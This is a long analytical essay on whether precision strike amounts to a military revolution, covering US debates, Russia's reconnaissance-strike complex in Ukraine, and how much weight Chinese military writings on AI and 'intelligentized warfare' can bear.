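The political scientist Stephen Biddle denied that there had been a military revolution. In a 2005 exchange he wrote that none of the proposed definitions identified a single period of revolutionary change in conventional warfare since 1918. In his view, armies learned during the First World War to survive heavy firepower through cover, concealment, dispersal and close cooperation between infantry and artillery. Soldiers who do these things well can still survive, while those who do them badly die in larger numbers as weapons improve. On this view, the United States won easily mainly because its enemies fought badly.

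Krepinevich's 2003 article offers some evidence for Biddle's side. He pointed out that the small teams who directed air strikes in Afghanistan in 2001 had a precedent in 1972, when a few American advisers in South Vietnam used air power to stop a large North Vietnamese offensive. He thought the earlier feat was perhaps more impressive, because the North Vietnamese army was a formidable opponent, unlike the Taliban. He also thought that the Iraqi army of 2003 would have been familiar to the Germans of 1940. He concluded that it was premature to say the revolution had arrived, because a real one replaces an old way of war rather than just making a country better at it.

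The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments objected that Biddle had made his claim more plausible by restricting it to conventional war, which let him avoid explaining nuclear weapons. That objection is weak here because the Soviet theory was also about conventional war. A better reply uses a definition the Center quotes from Richard Hundley of the RAND Corporation, in which a revolution either makes a core skill of a dominant military obsolete or creates a new one. In 1991 the United States had begun to show a new skill, the ability to hit almost any target whose location it knew. It had not made anyone's tanks or aircraft carriers obsolete, so whether this counts as a revolution depends on which half of the definition a reader cares about.

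Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia* describes a disagreement about the Gulf War among believers in the revolution. Some saw the war as the start of an era of efficient long-range warfare, and others saw it as the high point of older trends that might soon reverse. A forecaster does not have to settle this. There is good evidence that bombs became more effective, whatever the change is called, but Biddle's argument is a good reason not to assume that the same bombs would do as well against a skilled army that hides.

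The critics were most clearly right about the larger promises that followed in the 1990s. Admiral William Owens, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that by about 2015 American commanders could have near-perfect information about everything observable in an area 200 nautical miles on each side, large enough to cover North Korea. The Center judged in 2010 that fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan had repeatedly shown the opposite. *From Revolution to Reality* (Laird 2026) describes the same decade's promise of quick and clean wars and concludes that "it did not turn out that way." Krepinevich had been more careful in 1992, warning that decoys, tunnels, weather and forests would hide targets and that enemies would study Iraq's mistakes.

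### Why the duels did not come

American planners in the 1990s expected other advanced countries to copy the new way of fighting. *Precision Strike*, Watts's summary of the period for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), reports that much of the analysis and war-gaming assumed long-distance duels between opposing reconnaissance-strike complexes. This expectation had good precedent, since the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and matched the American intercontinental nuclear force by the early 1970s.

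In June 2011 Watts found that the expected rivals with matching capabilities had not appeared. According to CSBA's announcement of his study, the United States was still the only power able to carry out such strikes globally. He reported the same in 2013 and added that American forces had never fought an enemy with comparable long-range systems.

This finding depends on how Watts defined long range. He counted a strike as long-range, whatever the distance, if it needed a network that could find a target and direct a weapon to it almost at once. By this definition, the stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad's telephone exchange in 1991 made a short-range strike, because intelligence staff had chosen the building beforehand and the pilot found it with the aircraft's own sensors. A drone over Pakistan that fires a small missile on instructions from Nevada makes a long-range strike. The definition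 is sensible because the network was central to the Soviet idea, but it also makes the American monopoly look larger, since a country with many accurate missiles and a list of airfields to hit does not qualify.

Watts gave two reasons for the slow spread. Other countries did not plan to fight all over the world, so they needed such forces less than the United States did. Britain and France had the technical ability to build them but would not pay for them. Russia probably had the ability too, but it lacked the money after the Cold War, and its war in Chechnya and its 2008 war with Georgia did not call for long-range complexes.

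The other reason was that the networks are very hard to build and keep working in combat, harder than buying the missiles. The problem Soviet planners faced with moving tanks is worse at sea. Ten minutes after an enemy launches a missile at it, an aircraft carrier moving at 30 knots can be anywhere in an area of about 79 square nautical miles.

Production limits may also have mattered. By the ninth week of the war in Afghanistan in late 2001, American forces had used about half of their roughly 10,000 JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones. The Pentagon could raise output from 750 kits a month to 2,000 within a year because a factory was already making them. A second production line later raised output to 5,000 a month. A country with a few hundred imported weapons could use them to impressive effect for a week and then run out.

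Marshall had already given the first of Watts's reasons in a 1992 memorandum to the Secretary of Defense. He wrote that the most capable potential competitors were American allies with "no strong incentive to compete", and that Russia could probably not compete effectively for a decade or more. Someone who read only that page would have forecast slow spread. Yet by Watts's account, most of the Pentagon's analysis and war-gaming in the 1990s concentrated on an equal opponent armed with its own long-range complexes. Planners may have kept returning to the opponent they were least likely to face because a war game needs a challenging enemy.

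The office's 2010 study of how fast such revolutions spread supports giving more weight to incentives. It lists at least thirty factors in eight groups, from national traditions to promotion rules, which is enough to explain almost any outcome in hindsight. But it also reports that threats seem to move military organisations more than opportunities do. In the 1990s, Japan and Germany had an opportunity to build complexes but faced no threat that required them. Krepinevich ranked them first among possible competitors because he sorted countries mainly by what they could afford and build.

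### Short-range weapons after 2013

Watts expected cheap guided rockets, shells and short-range missiles to spread much faster, "widely and rapidly during the next decade". These weapons don't need an elaborate network to hit fixed targets such as ports and airfields. He cited an American kit, with a target price under $3,000, that screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell. At a range of 30 kilometres, half of unguided shells land within 260 metres of the aiming point, compared with about 30 metres for shells with the kit.

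That forecast has held up well. In January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at the Al Asad air base in Iraq, where American troops were stationed, and hit several buildings. From late 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen fired anti-ship ballistic missiles at merchant ships and American warships in the Red Sea. Russia and Ukraine have used guided weapons heavily against each other. American forces can therefore no longer assume, as they could when Watts wrote, that their enemies will lack precision weapons. They have still not fought an equal opponent like the one in the 1990s war games.

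The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments wrote in 2010 that the American monopoly was ending. Its best guess was that the services would have to change how they fight within fifteen to twenty years, or between 2025 and 2030. It cautioned that nobody had tried the new methods in a major war between capable opponents, so even a correct date would be little help in predicting which side's methods would work.

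Krepinevich had wanted the Pentagon to track the spread more systematically. He proposed a list of warning signs that a state had decided to compete, and suggested that intelligence agencies use it to decide what to collect. Unlike his three categories of competitor, the list would have separated countries that could build a complex from those that intended to. An office would also have had to maintain the list for decades. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment disbanded and asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's current priorities.

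## Russia's reconnaissance-strike writings and the war in Ukraine

Russia inherited the Soviet General Staff, its journals and its theory of future war, but not the money to act on the theory. Russian officers kept writing about the reconnaissance-strike complex for three decades. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, analysts could compare these writings with a long record of combat, which they could not do during the Cold War.

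### From the Gulf War to the "New Look"

The Department of Defense's mid-1990s study *Impact of the RMA on Russian Military Affairs* collects what Russian theorists concluded from the 1991 Gulf War. They held that superiority in the new kind of war came from superior command, communications and reconnaissance. They expected attack to dominate defence, manoeuvre to replace positional fighting, and wars to be short. They estimated that a full air offensive would take 50,000 to 70,000 cruise missiles, remotely piloted aircraft and more exotic weapons.

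The same theorists admitted that Russia could develop such weapons but could not afford to mass-produce them. The study forecast that Russia would probably be unable to match American military technology for at least 10 to 15 years, but might leap ahead in the longer run by using technology sold on the world market.

Russia remained short of long-range precision weapons. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that Vladimir Slipchenko, a leading theorist of long-range precision war, thought Russia would need up to 9,000 of them. In 2021 Russia built 56 Kh-101 cruise missiles. At that rate, building 9,000 would take about 160 years. Russia also made other missiles, but they could not have closed a gap of that size.

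Reform began after the Russian army performed badly in Georgia in 2008. Under the "New Look" programme, Russia bought modern aircraft and missiles, hired more professional soldiers and formed battalion tactical groups. Each group combined one battalion of armour and infantry with artillery and reconnaissance units that a much larger formation would normally control. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) judged that the change to a compact, high-technology force "appears already close to completion".

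These groups had by then fought in eastern Ukraine. At Debaltseve and Donetsk Airport in 2014 and 2015, Russian units routinely hit Ukrainian forces within minutes of finding them. In May 2018 two American specialists, Grau and Bartles, described a system that linked reconnaissance to artillery in close to real time. They judged it mature, as their title, *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age*, indicates. But that year the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, told the Academy of Military Science that Russia was creating such complexes, which suggests that the work was unfinished.

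The Donbas battles were much better evidence than any article, because the units had to find and hit a real enemy. But they took place in small areas that Russia could fill with drones and other sensors, so they could not show whether the army could do the same along a whole front.

### The forecasts of early 2022

*The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) reviewed 181 pre-war analyses, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media. Between 10 and 20 specialists dominated the discussion, and nearly all of them expected Russia to surround or seize Kyiv within days and defeat Ukraine's regular forces within weeks. According to one article from January 2022, Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine.

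The reconnaissance-strike complex appears directly in these forecasts. An article in *Foreign Policy* on 21 January 2022 pointed out that Russian forces had "repeatedly practiced the use of long-range strike and tactical fires cued by drones". They had done so in training and in Syria, but this experience was weak evidence of how they would perform against a large army that moved, hid and shot back.

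Cohen and O'Brien write that Russia's modernization, sophisticated doctrine and combat experience impressed the analysts. All three looked stronger than they were. Russia's Zapad exercises of 2017 and 2021 moved large forces over long distances, but the planners scripted few obstacles. In Ukraine, Russian pilots needed experience of flying through hostile air defences. A RAND article reported that 92 per cent of Russian military pilots had recent combat experience in Syria, but acknowledged that they had little experience of this kind.

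Equipment lists probably misled analysts more than doctrine did. In the foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's report, the historian Hew Strachan argues that pre-war assessments began with the *Military Balance*, an annual count of each country's troops and weapons. On paper, Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. But it had only about 175,000 troops on the border, for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. Russian doctrine described how all that equipment would work together, which led analysts to trust the totals more than they should have.

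Analysts paid little attention to corruption and supply, though evidence of corruption was available. A 2020 article in *The Economist* that praised Russia's military reforms also reported that prosecutors had charged 2,800 military officials with corruption in a single year.

### The analysts' replies

Cohen and O'Brien had both been calling for the analysts to answer for their mistakes since the spring of 2022, so they were not neutral judges. Strachan also acknowledges that some of the pre-war predictions looked better by 2024.

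In *Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, 2022), an analyst of the Russian military admitted that many in the field were shocked, but warned against drawing sweeping conclusions about Russian power from one bungled operation. An analyst writing for CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, went further, arguing that the invasion plan did not reflect Russian strategy, doctrine, exercises or past operations. It did not even have one overall commander. On this view, the analysts had described the Russian army correctly, but the Kremlin misused it.

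A group of retired US Army officers made a similar case for reading doctrine in *How Russia Fights* (Donnelly, Ryan and colleagues, 2025). They had taught a course on the Russian army that drew on Russian doctrine, theory, journals, exercises and recent wars. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, their students planned an imaginary invasion as an exercise. The officers wrote that the course "held up quite well", though there were some surprises and some things they had overlooked. They were judging their own course, but it aimed to teach how Russian units operate, which is more modest than predicting who would win.

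Russia's bad plan explains much of its failure at Kyiv, but it explains less about why its reconnaissance-fire complex was slow. The complex was still slow after Russia retreated from Kyiv and concentrated on the Donbas, where a narrower front, familiar ground and plentiful ammunition suited it about as well as the conditions of any war could.

Russian planners also appear to have trusted their own theories too much. *A Brutal Examination* (2022), an article in the journal *Survival*, lists "overreliance on esoteric doctrine" among the causes of the Russian failure. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find that the opening campaign depended on two theories: that front-line units could find and hit targets quickly, and that cruise-missile salvos could throw Ukraine's rear into disarray. Yet the planners used fewer missiles than the theory called for. A Russian author had estimated in 2019 that destroying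 a well-defended airbase would take about 18 cruise missiles. In 2022 Russia fired five to nine at each of several Ukrainian airbases, and the Ukrainian air force kept flying.

The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) offers the broadest defence, that wars are inherently hard to predict. That is true, so forecasts of war should have wide margins of error, but those of early 2022 had hardly any.

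### How slow the cycle was in 2022

The first strikes sometimes worked well. Captured maps showed that Russian planners knew the positions of Ukraine's 59th Brigade, and an early bombardment destroyed half its vehicles. But Russia had located these targets before the war, so hitting them did not require a fast reconnaissance-strike cycle.

The delays mattered once Ukrainian units began to move. Ukrainian soldiers who came under fire in the spring and summer of 2022 recalled close to three hours between detection and shelling. Three hours is 18 to 30 times the Soviet norm of 6 to 10 minutes. *Adaptation Under Fire*, a paper by Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis, cites Russian reports of frequent delays of up to four hours. Russian performance was uneven, however, and one Ukrainian battery came under drone-directed fire while still getting into position.

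Borsari gives six causes, including broken communications and too few drones. Russia had only six suitable reconnaissance satellites, three with cameras and three with radar. Most army units either lacked the official Strelets command computer or misused it. Missile strikes were slower still because officers had to send data on Ukrainian air defences to Moscow, which passed it to the military districts for inclusion in a 24-hour strike plan. Sandboxx's *NATO can’t ignore the Russian military’s faster, more dangerous kill chain* quotes researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, who concluded in November 2022 that Russian forces were "usually striking too late rather than not at all".

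Russian artillery was still deadly. By June 2022 it was killing up to 100 Ukrainian soldiers a day, and Ukrainian troops reported 10 to 20 incoming rounds for each one they fired. A journalist saw Russian launchers fire 480 rockets at one position. This was the older Soviet method, in which gunners calculated how many shells would make destruction a near certainty, and an army with enough ammunition could use it without a reconnaissance-strike complex.

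### Cheap drones speed it up

In the second half of 2022, Ukraine used American guided rockets to destroy Russian ammunition stores and made its own units smaller and harder to find. Russia could no longer rely on firing large numbers of shells, and its forces adopted the Lancet, a loitering munition (a small drone that can circle in search of a target before diving into it).

A Lancet crew usually works with a second drone such as the Z-16, which can stay up for four hours. The Z-16 finds a target, keeps watching it and relays the control signal. The Lancet, which can fly for only about 40 minutes, then flies in to strike. If it misses, the Z-16 operator calls for another. This partly solves the problem that troubled Soviet planners, because the Z-16 keeps the target in view during the delay between finding it and striking it.

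| Period | Weapons | Speed of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Artillery in the Donbas | Minutes |
| Spring and summer 2022 | Artillery | Frequent delays of up to four hours, sometimes much less |
| 2022 | Long-range missiles against air defences | Data sent through Moscow into a 24-hour plan |
| From 2023 | Lancets with a spotter drone | Continuous watch until the strike |
| 2023–25 | Long-range missiles and drones | Waves typically 4 to 8 days apart |

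LostArmour, a pro-Russian website, recorded about 120 Lancet strikes in 2022, 777 in 2023 and just over 1,800 in 2024. About 1,300 of the 2024 strikes targeted artillery. The site can count only strikes that someone recorded and released, so failures are probably under-represented. Borsari uses its data, as do Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, and the same US European Command programme funded both papers, so their agreement that Russia has become faster is not fully independent.

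Kaushal and Cranny-Evans tested whether Lancet drones had reduced Russia's need for shells. In three sectors, weeks with more Lancet strikes had somewhat less shelling, with correlations of about −0.3. When they tested whether the strikes preceded the reductions in shelling, the estimates were in the expected direction but could have been due to chance. The drones added to Russia's older firepower more than they replaced it. Russia was still firing about 45,000 rounds a day in mid-2024 and dropped more than 40,000 glide bombs that year.

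First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target through a camera, spread even more widely. A volunteer who fought for Ukraine reported that 43 per cent of missions hit something, short of the 60 to 90 per cent that Soviet authors had expected of precision weapons. Jamming stopped about 31 per cent. If each drone's result were independent, two drones would have a 68 per cent chance of at least one hit, and four would have 89 per cent. The real chances are lower, because a jammer that stops one drone may stop the next. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming.

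Much of the network behind these weapons came from outside the official system. According to CEPA, Russian units share targets through Android software, ordinary smartphones and terminals for Starlink, an American satellite service. State programmes and volunteers together deliver tens of thousands of FPV drones to the front every month.

Russia has since organised some of this improvisation by setting up the Rubicon Centre to develop drone tactics outside established doctrine. Rubicon's crews hunt Ukrainian drone teams, radars, jammers and supply vehicles up to 40 kilometres behind the front, and they reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of one Ukrainian brigade's drone units. Their drones include the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that can carry smaller drones into battle. In March 2026 a Ukrainian specialist said it was extremely hard to jam, according to The Insider.

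Russia's long-range strike campaign improved more in scale than in speed. From late 2022 Russia put its air operations under tighter central control and added cheap Iranian-designed Shahed drones, which let it hit the same targets repeatedly. The gaps of several days between waves suggest that planning did not become much quicker and each plan covered more strikes.

### Function and form

Soviet and Russian writers described what the complex would do far better than what it would look like.

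| Expectation in the texts | War in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| Units scatter, and no area near the front is safe | Correct |
| Ground engagements reach out to 30 or 40 km | Correct; early Lancets flew 40 km |
| Guided weapons take over from massed shelling | Partly correct |
| Missiles, aircraft and guided shells do the work | Cheap drones took over much of it |
| Manoeuvre replaces positional fighting | Wrong; the front became largely static |
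| The war is short, and its opening may decide it | Wrong |

Slipchenko foresaw a fragmented battlefield much like the one in Ukraine, but he thought missiles would produce it. In the 1990s some Russian experts urged the arms industry to reject "cheap weapons that can be manufactured quickly", which they considered obsolete. A reader who used these texts to decide which factories to watch would have tracked cruise missile production and overlooked the workshops that made drones.

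The texts are useful for understanding how armies will have to behave, whatever form the complex takes. Rubicon blinds the enemy and attacks command posts, radars and jammers, tasks that Russian academics had assigned to artillery before the war. The 1990s theorists also said that a revolution occurs only when the new weapons become mass weapons and reach the lower levels of an army, which describes the FPV drone well. But the texts don't help predict dates, because the complex became common only when its parts became cheap, and nothing in them suggested that this would happen around 2023.

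The last two rows of the table show a more serious error. The theorists based their picture of war on the one-sided Gulf War. When both sides can find and hit whatever moves, attackers suffer at least as much as defenders.

### Artificial intelligence in the journals and at the front

Russian writing on military AI repeats much of this older theory. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) examines Russian military and security journals from 2014 to October 2024 and identifies seven common assumptions. Contributors expect AI to improve command, fill the battlefield with robots and make information superiority decisive. They also see it as a cheap way to offset stronger rivals, a revolutionary change in military power, a factor in nuclear deterrence and a condition of Russia's sovereignty.

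Some Russian military writers claim that AI might make weapons 5 to 15 times as effective. They leave unclear what they are measuring, as Marshal Ogarkov did with his tenfold gain. They are more careful about dates. In the early 2020s, several thought that autonomous combat robots would take 10 to 15 years to develop, which would mean the 2030s.

Official texts carry more authority than these articles. Russia made AI a priority of its arms programme in 2021, and in 2022 the defence ministry adopted a concept for using it. Both are good evidence of intention. Puranen and Kukkola caution that the theorists' debates do not entirely match what the ministry prepares for. While they wrote about information superiority and wars that might avoid ground combat, the ministry went on developing weapons for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence.

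The clearest use of AI at the front so far is automated terminal guidance, a much narrower application in which software on the drone steers the last part of its flight. Russia was using it by the end of 2023, and it helps when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In a March 2024 headline, *Forbes* reported that one Russian attack drone "now seems to identify its own targets". The "seems" was appropriate, because video of a strike rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target. CEPA describes Russia as still working to bring AI into command systems and weapons.

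The journals give most attention to AI that advises commanders through a single information network covering all the armed forces. Russian units got phones with mapping software and a guidance aid for a drone's final approach. The guidance aid met front-line troops' need to counter jamming, as did fibre-optic cable, which contains no AI.

Since 2022, Russian theory has followed practice more closely. Military authors now argue over whether drone brigades need guns, and a former chief of the General Staff wants artillery to fire precision rounds from single guns instead of whole batteries. Such articles are fairly good evidence of what the army has learned, because units already do much of what the articles describe. Proposals for breaking the deadlock deserve less trust. Several authors propose using precision strikes to open "tunnels" for fast-moving units to advance through, with helicopters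 carrying drone crews ahead to protect the route. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found no evidence that these ideas work or that the Russian army has agreed on them.

### Judging the texts on the four questions

Russian officers correctly predicted that fast links between sensors and weapons would change war, but they misjudged which side would benefit. Their writings were most reliable about Russia's intentions. Russia did mean to adopt the reconnaissance-strike complex, and its reforms, purchases and exercises after 2008 all supported what the officers wrote.

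In February 2022, a forecaster should have judged that Russia had partly fielded a reconnaissance-strike complex. It had trained units and some good equipment, but few Lancets, only a handful of large Orion attack drones and too few satellites. Analysts could not have learned of those shortages from doctrine, but they might have by counting the right equipment. The *Military Balance* approach went wrong partly because analysts looked at tanks, troops and aircraft instead of the sensors and guided munitions that a complex needs. By 2024, after two years of wartime funding and pressure, Russia had fielded a working version in large numbers.

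The texts were least useful for judging performance in battle, and the evidence on that is still mixed. In December 2024, the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command published an article finding that Russia still struggled to deliver precision fire on moving targets at the scale its principles implied, and that a lack of human analysis left it open to deception (TRADOC 2024). Weather remains a weakness for both armies. In October and November 2025, cloud and rain grounded Ukrainian drones near Pokrovsk and let larger groups of Russian soldiers slip through, according to ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*. The institute's 2026 assessment, *Ukraine’s Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks Herald the Start*, describes both sides as having a "tactical reconnaissance strike complex" that makes large-scale manoeuvre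 extremely difficult, though not impossible. Russia spent 2025 trying to restore such manoeuvre with longer-range drones and, by the institute's account, largely failed.

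## What Chinese military writings say about AI, and how much weight they bear

Analysts could check Russian theory against the war in Ukraine, but they can't yet test Chinese theory this way because China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has not fought a war in more than four decades. Someone reading Chinese officers on AI is in much the same position as an American who read Marshal Ogarkov in 1984, though with far more to read. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 2,513 articles that mentioned AI or unmanned systems in the 2025 issues of *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, or about seven a day.

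### A third era of war

Chinese authors call war shaped by AI and autonomous machines "intelligentized warfare". Like the Soviet theorists, they divide modern military history into eras and think a new one is beginning. In their account, mechanized war gave armies stronger and faster machines, "informatized" war joined the machines into networks, and intelligentized war will have machines do some of the thinking. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) reported that PLA theorists assign each era its own "space" and took their lessons for the first two eras from foreign wars.

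Chinese military writers had no war to study for the third era. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, found that the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, a Go champion, had deeply influenced them. The PLA held high-level seminars on what the result meant for command.

| Era | Main means | Where the contest takes place | Source of the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanized | Vehicles, ships and aircraft with range and firepower | Physical space | Second World War |
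| Informatized | Networks that connect them | Information space | American operations in the 1991 Gulf War |
| Intelligentized | AI and autonomous machines | "Cognitive space" | AlphaGo and American programmes |

The eras overlap. In 2020 China's defence ministry announced that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and made significant progress with networks. Under the next national five-year plan, the armed forces were to pursue all three kinds of modernization together.

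Few Chinese authors define the new era. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a Center for Naval Analyses study of 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020, found no agreed definition. One group of Chinese authors offered a definition in which AI serves to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". This definition leaves open how much human intelligence AI should replace, the question PLA authors disagree about most.

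Like the Soviet forecasters, Chinese theorists have the Marxist habit of looking for sudden leaps. *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, an October 2026 article in PLA Daily, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology forces armies to fight differently, often against their commanders' will. Other writers expect neural networks to make such a leap, suddenly gaining new abilities once they have enough data and neurons, and cite ChatGPT as proof.

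### Command, swarms and cognition

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel, surveys all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with military AI, including 40 on command decisions, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on cognition and 10 on situational awareness.

Authors who write about command expect AI to help in three phases. At first, a commander planning an operation asks a language model about similar past wars. Later, the model drafts reconnaissance plans, fire plans and eventually the whole operational plan from the commander's guidance. In the last phase, AI dominates decisions from planning to combat. Some authors thought this phase was likely because AI had already outscored 90 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, so it might also surpass most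 commanders. That argument is weak because commanders, unlike exam candidates, have to make decisions while an opponent is trying to deceive them.

The Chinese writers surveyed by Pollpeter and Kerrigan discussed swarms more than any other unmanned operation. Thousands of cheap drones would scout, jam, deceive and attack together, exhausting an expensive defence. A ship with 100 interceptors, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying one drone, could expect to destroy 90 out of 150 drones and then face the other 60 with no interceptors left. Other writers in the survey expected nearly the opposite from AI, that smaller forces would achieve what large ones did before.

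The contest over cognition is harder to define. Its most practical form is corrupting the data and algorithms that enemy commanders rely on, so that they react late or misjudge the situation. It also covers propaganda, deepfakes and messages targeted using people's browsing history. The most extreme claims are about controlling brains directly. One author cited unnamed media reports that American forces had used a brain-control weapon on Iraqi insurgents in 2007. Another described an ordinary use of electronic warfare, in which Russian troops in Syria took over 6 of 13 attacking drones, as the prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain".

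Foreign readers can easily give these passages too much weight. A paper on the Japan Ministry of Defense website states that Chinese thinkers have clearly made direct control of the enemy's will the core concept of intelligentized warfare. Some have done so, but in 2023 *PLA Daily* carried almost three times as many articles on command decisions as on cognition.

### Which texts carry the most authority

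Outsiders can't read the most authoritative Chinese texts on AI in war. The PLA's operational regulations are its nearest equivalent to Western doctrine. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. The public texts are therefore less authoritative than the ones outsiders can't see, as the Soviet journals were less authoritative than General Danilevich's classified volumes.

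| Public text, from most to least authoritative | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping's statements | The leadership's priorities | Almost no detail |
| Defence white papers | The government's official position | Foreigners are a main audience |
| *Science of Military Strategy* (2020) | What senior officers study | A textbook, not an order |
| *China Military Science* | Debate among senior officers and scholars | Authors argue for their own ideas |
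| *PLA Daily* forum articles | What officers may say in public | Huge numbers, mostly general |
| Individual authors elsewhere | Expert knowledge, if they have it | They may speak only for themselves |

Xi leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. On 30 July 2026 he presided over a Politburo study session on military modernization. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the PLA to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The speech is strong evidence that the leadership wants the technology, but the report mentions no specific AI weapon, spending figure or deadline.

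In 2017 Xi told the PLA to "accelerate" military intelligentization, and in 2026 he told it to build the system "gradually". A reader trained on FitzGerald's work might notice the change in wording, but it doesn't show a slowdown. The first instruction was about development in general, and the second was about a complete system, which could take decades to build even if the PLA hurries.

White papers have the government's full approval, but they are also public relations. The 2019 paper noted the growing role of "intelligence" in warfare. Chang said the 2015 paper did not formally direct military policy, and thought it more useful for learning how Beijing wanted the PLA to look and which foreign criticisms worried Beijing.

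Readers disagree most about how much weight to give the *Science of Military Strategy*. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes the 2020 edition, from the PLA's National Defense University, as a core textbook for senior officers that includes new material on intelligentization. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute called the book a "capstone document" when it issued a machine translation, *In Their Own Words*. But the Air Force's Air University, which hosts that translation, warns that the textbook series is "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking".

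Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, ignored that sort of warning and treated the book as "a roadmap for the PLA's doctrinal transformation". An analyst can usefully learn from a textbook what the next generation of generals has had to study, but a textbook doesn't commit anyone to buying anything. The Academy of Military Sciences publishes another book with the same title. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* considers that series generally authoritative because the academy is central to forming strategic thought. The academy's 2013 edition appeared four years before Xi called for intelligentization.

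Senior officers can make bolder proposals in *China Military Science*, the country's leading defence journal. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes two articles from a summer issue. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In the other, scholars from the same university and another wanted algorithms to help commanders process information and make plans. Whether AI automates decisions or helps commanders make them matters a great deal, but the report gives Zhu's words in translation, so they are a poor basis for fine distinctions.

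In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in *PLA Daily*'s Military Forum, Rong and Hu (2025) expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at a human level, to disrupt ideas about war far more than mechanization or networks had. They wanted it to stay under human control. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so he knows more about military software than most contributors. His expertise is a good reason to take the argument more seriously than its venue alone would warrant, but it isn't evidence of a PLA programme. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing.

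### Missing sources and foreign readers

Access to these texts is patchy. The translator of Rong and Hu used a PDF of the complete newspaper issue, but the link to it on the PLA's website no longer works. The article is still available there and on several other Chinese sites, so readers have lost only an easy way to see how the editors laid out the page. Bresnick described a more serious risk. As political control in China tightens, experts may censor themselves and the state may remove whole publications. Foreign collections would then contain fewer critics even if officers' views had not changed.

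Translation is also a problem, because the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The same translator criticised an October 2025 analysis for treating such phrases in policy documents as signs that human-level AI had become central to Beijing's strategy. Much of the evidence fitted "general-purpose AI" better.

Reports of the July 2026 session show how much a text for foreigners can differ from the domestic one. The Chinese and English versions match closely on AI, but only the Chinese version, from Xinhua, includes a paragraph in which Xi called for a more integrated national strategic system and told ministries and local governments to give the armed forces strong support. That paragraph is relevant to AI because the PLA hopes to use the work of civilian companies and universities. The omission need not be deliberate,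 since the English report is shorter throughout, but an analyst who read only English would have missed the paragraph.

### What Western readers concluded

Kania's study appeared in November 2017, a month after Xi's call to accelerate. She judged that the PLA was still in "the early stages of speculation and experimentation" with AI and appeared to have no formal strategy for it. She also thought the PLA might be more willing than the United States to take people "out of the loop" and let machines act without human approval. In 2020 Michael Dahm, writing for War on the Rocks, described a lively internal debate but called the Chinese military opaque about its intentions.

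In September 2021 Bassler and Noon wrote that the PLA had "yet to adopt a definition, let alone a formal plan", and that the theorists' writings were not authoritative. They left open whether China was close to a real revolution or "merely stumbling along" behind American ideas. In October Pollpeter and Kerrigan found the debate unsettled but still expected the PLA to adopt AI, because its leaders had ordered it and the military benefits were obvious.

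These readers were more careful than many of the Americans who read Soviet journals. They said which texts they had used and what the texts could not show. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because they often read the same newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and a theme its editors favour will appear in every survey that relies on it. The paper supplied 69 per cent of the articles Pollpeter and Kerrigan used and all of those Takagi used. NIDS (2022), a Japanese study of intelligentized warfare, also relied largely on it.

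Analysts also make small errors. Takagi wrote that the concept of intelligentization did not come up at the 2017 party congress, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote Xi's sentence about it from that congress.

### Borrowed ideas and Chinese plans

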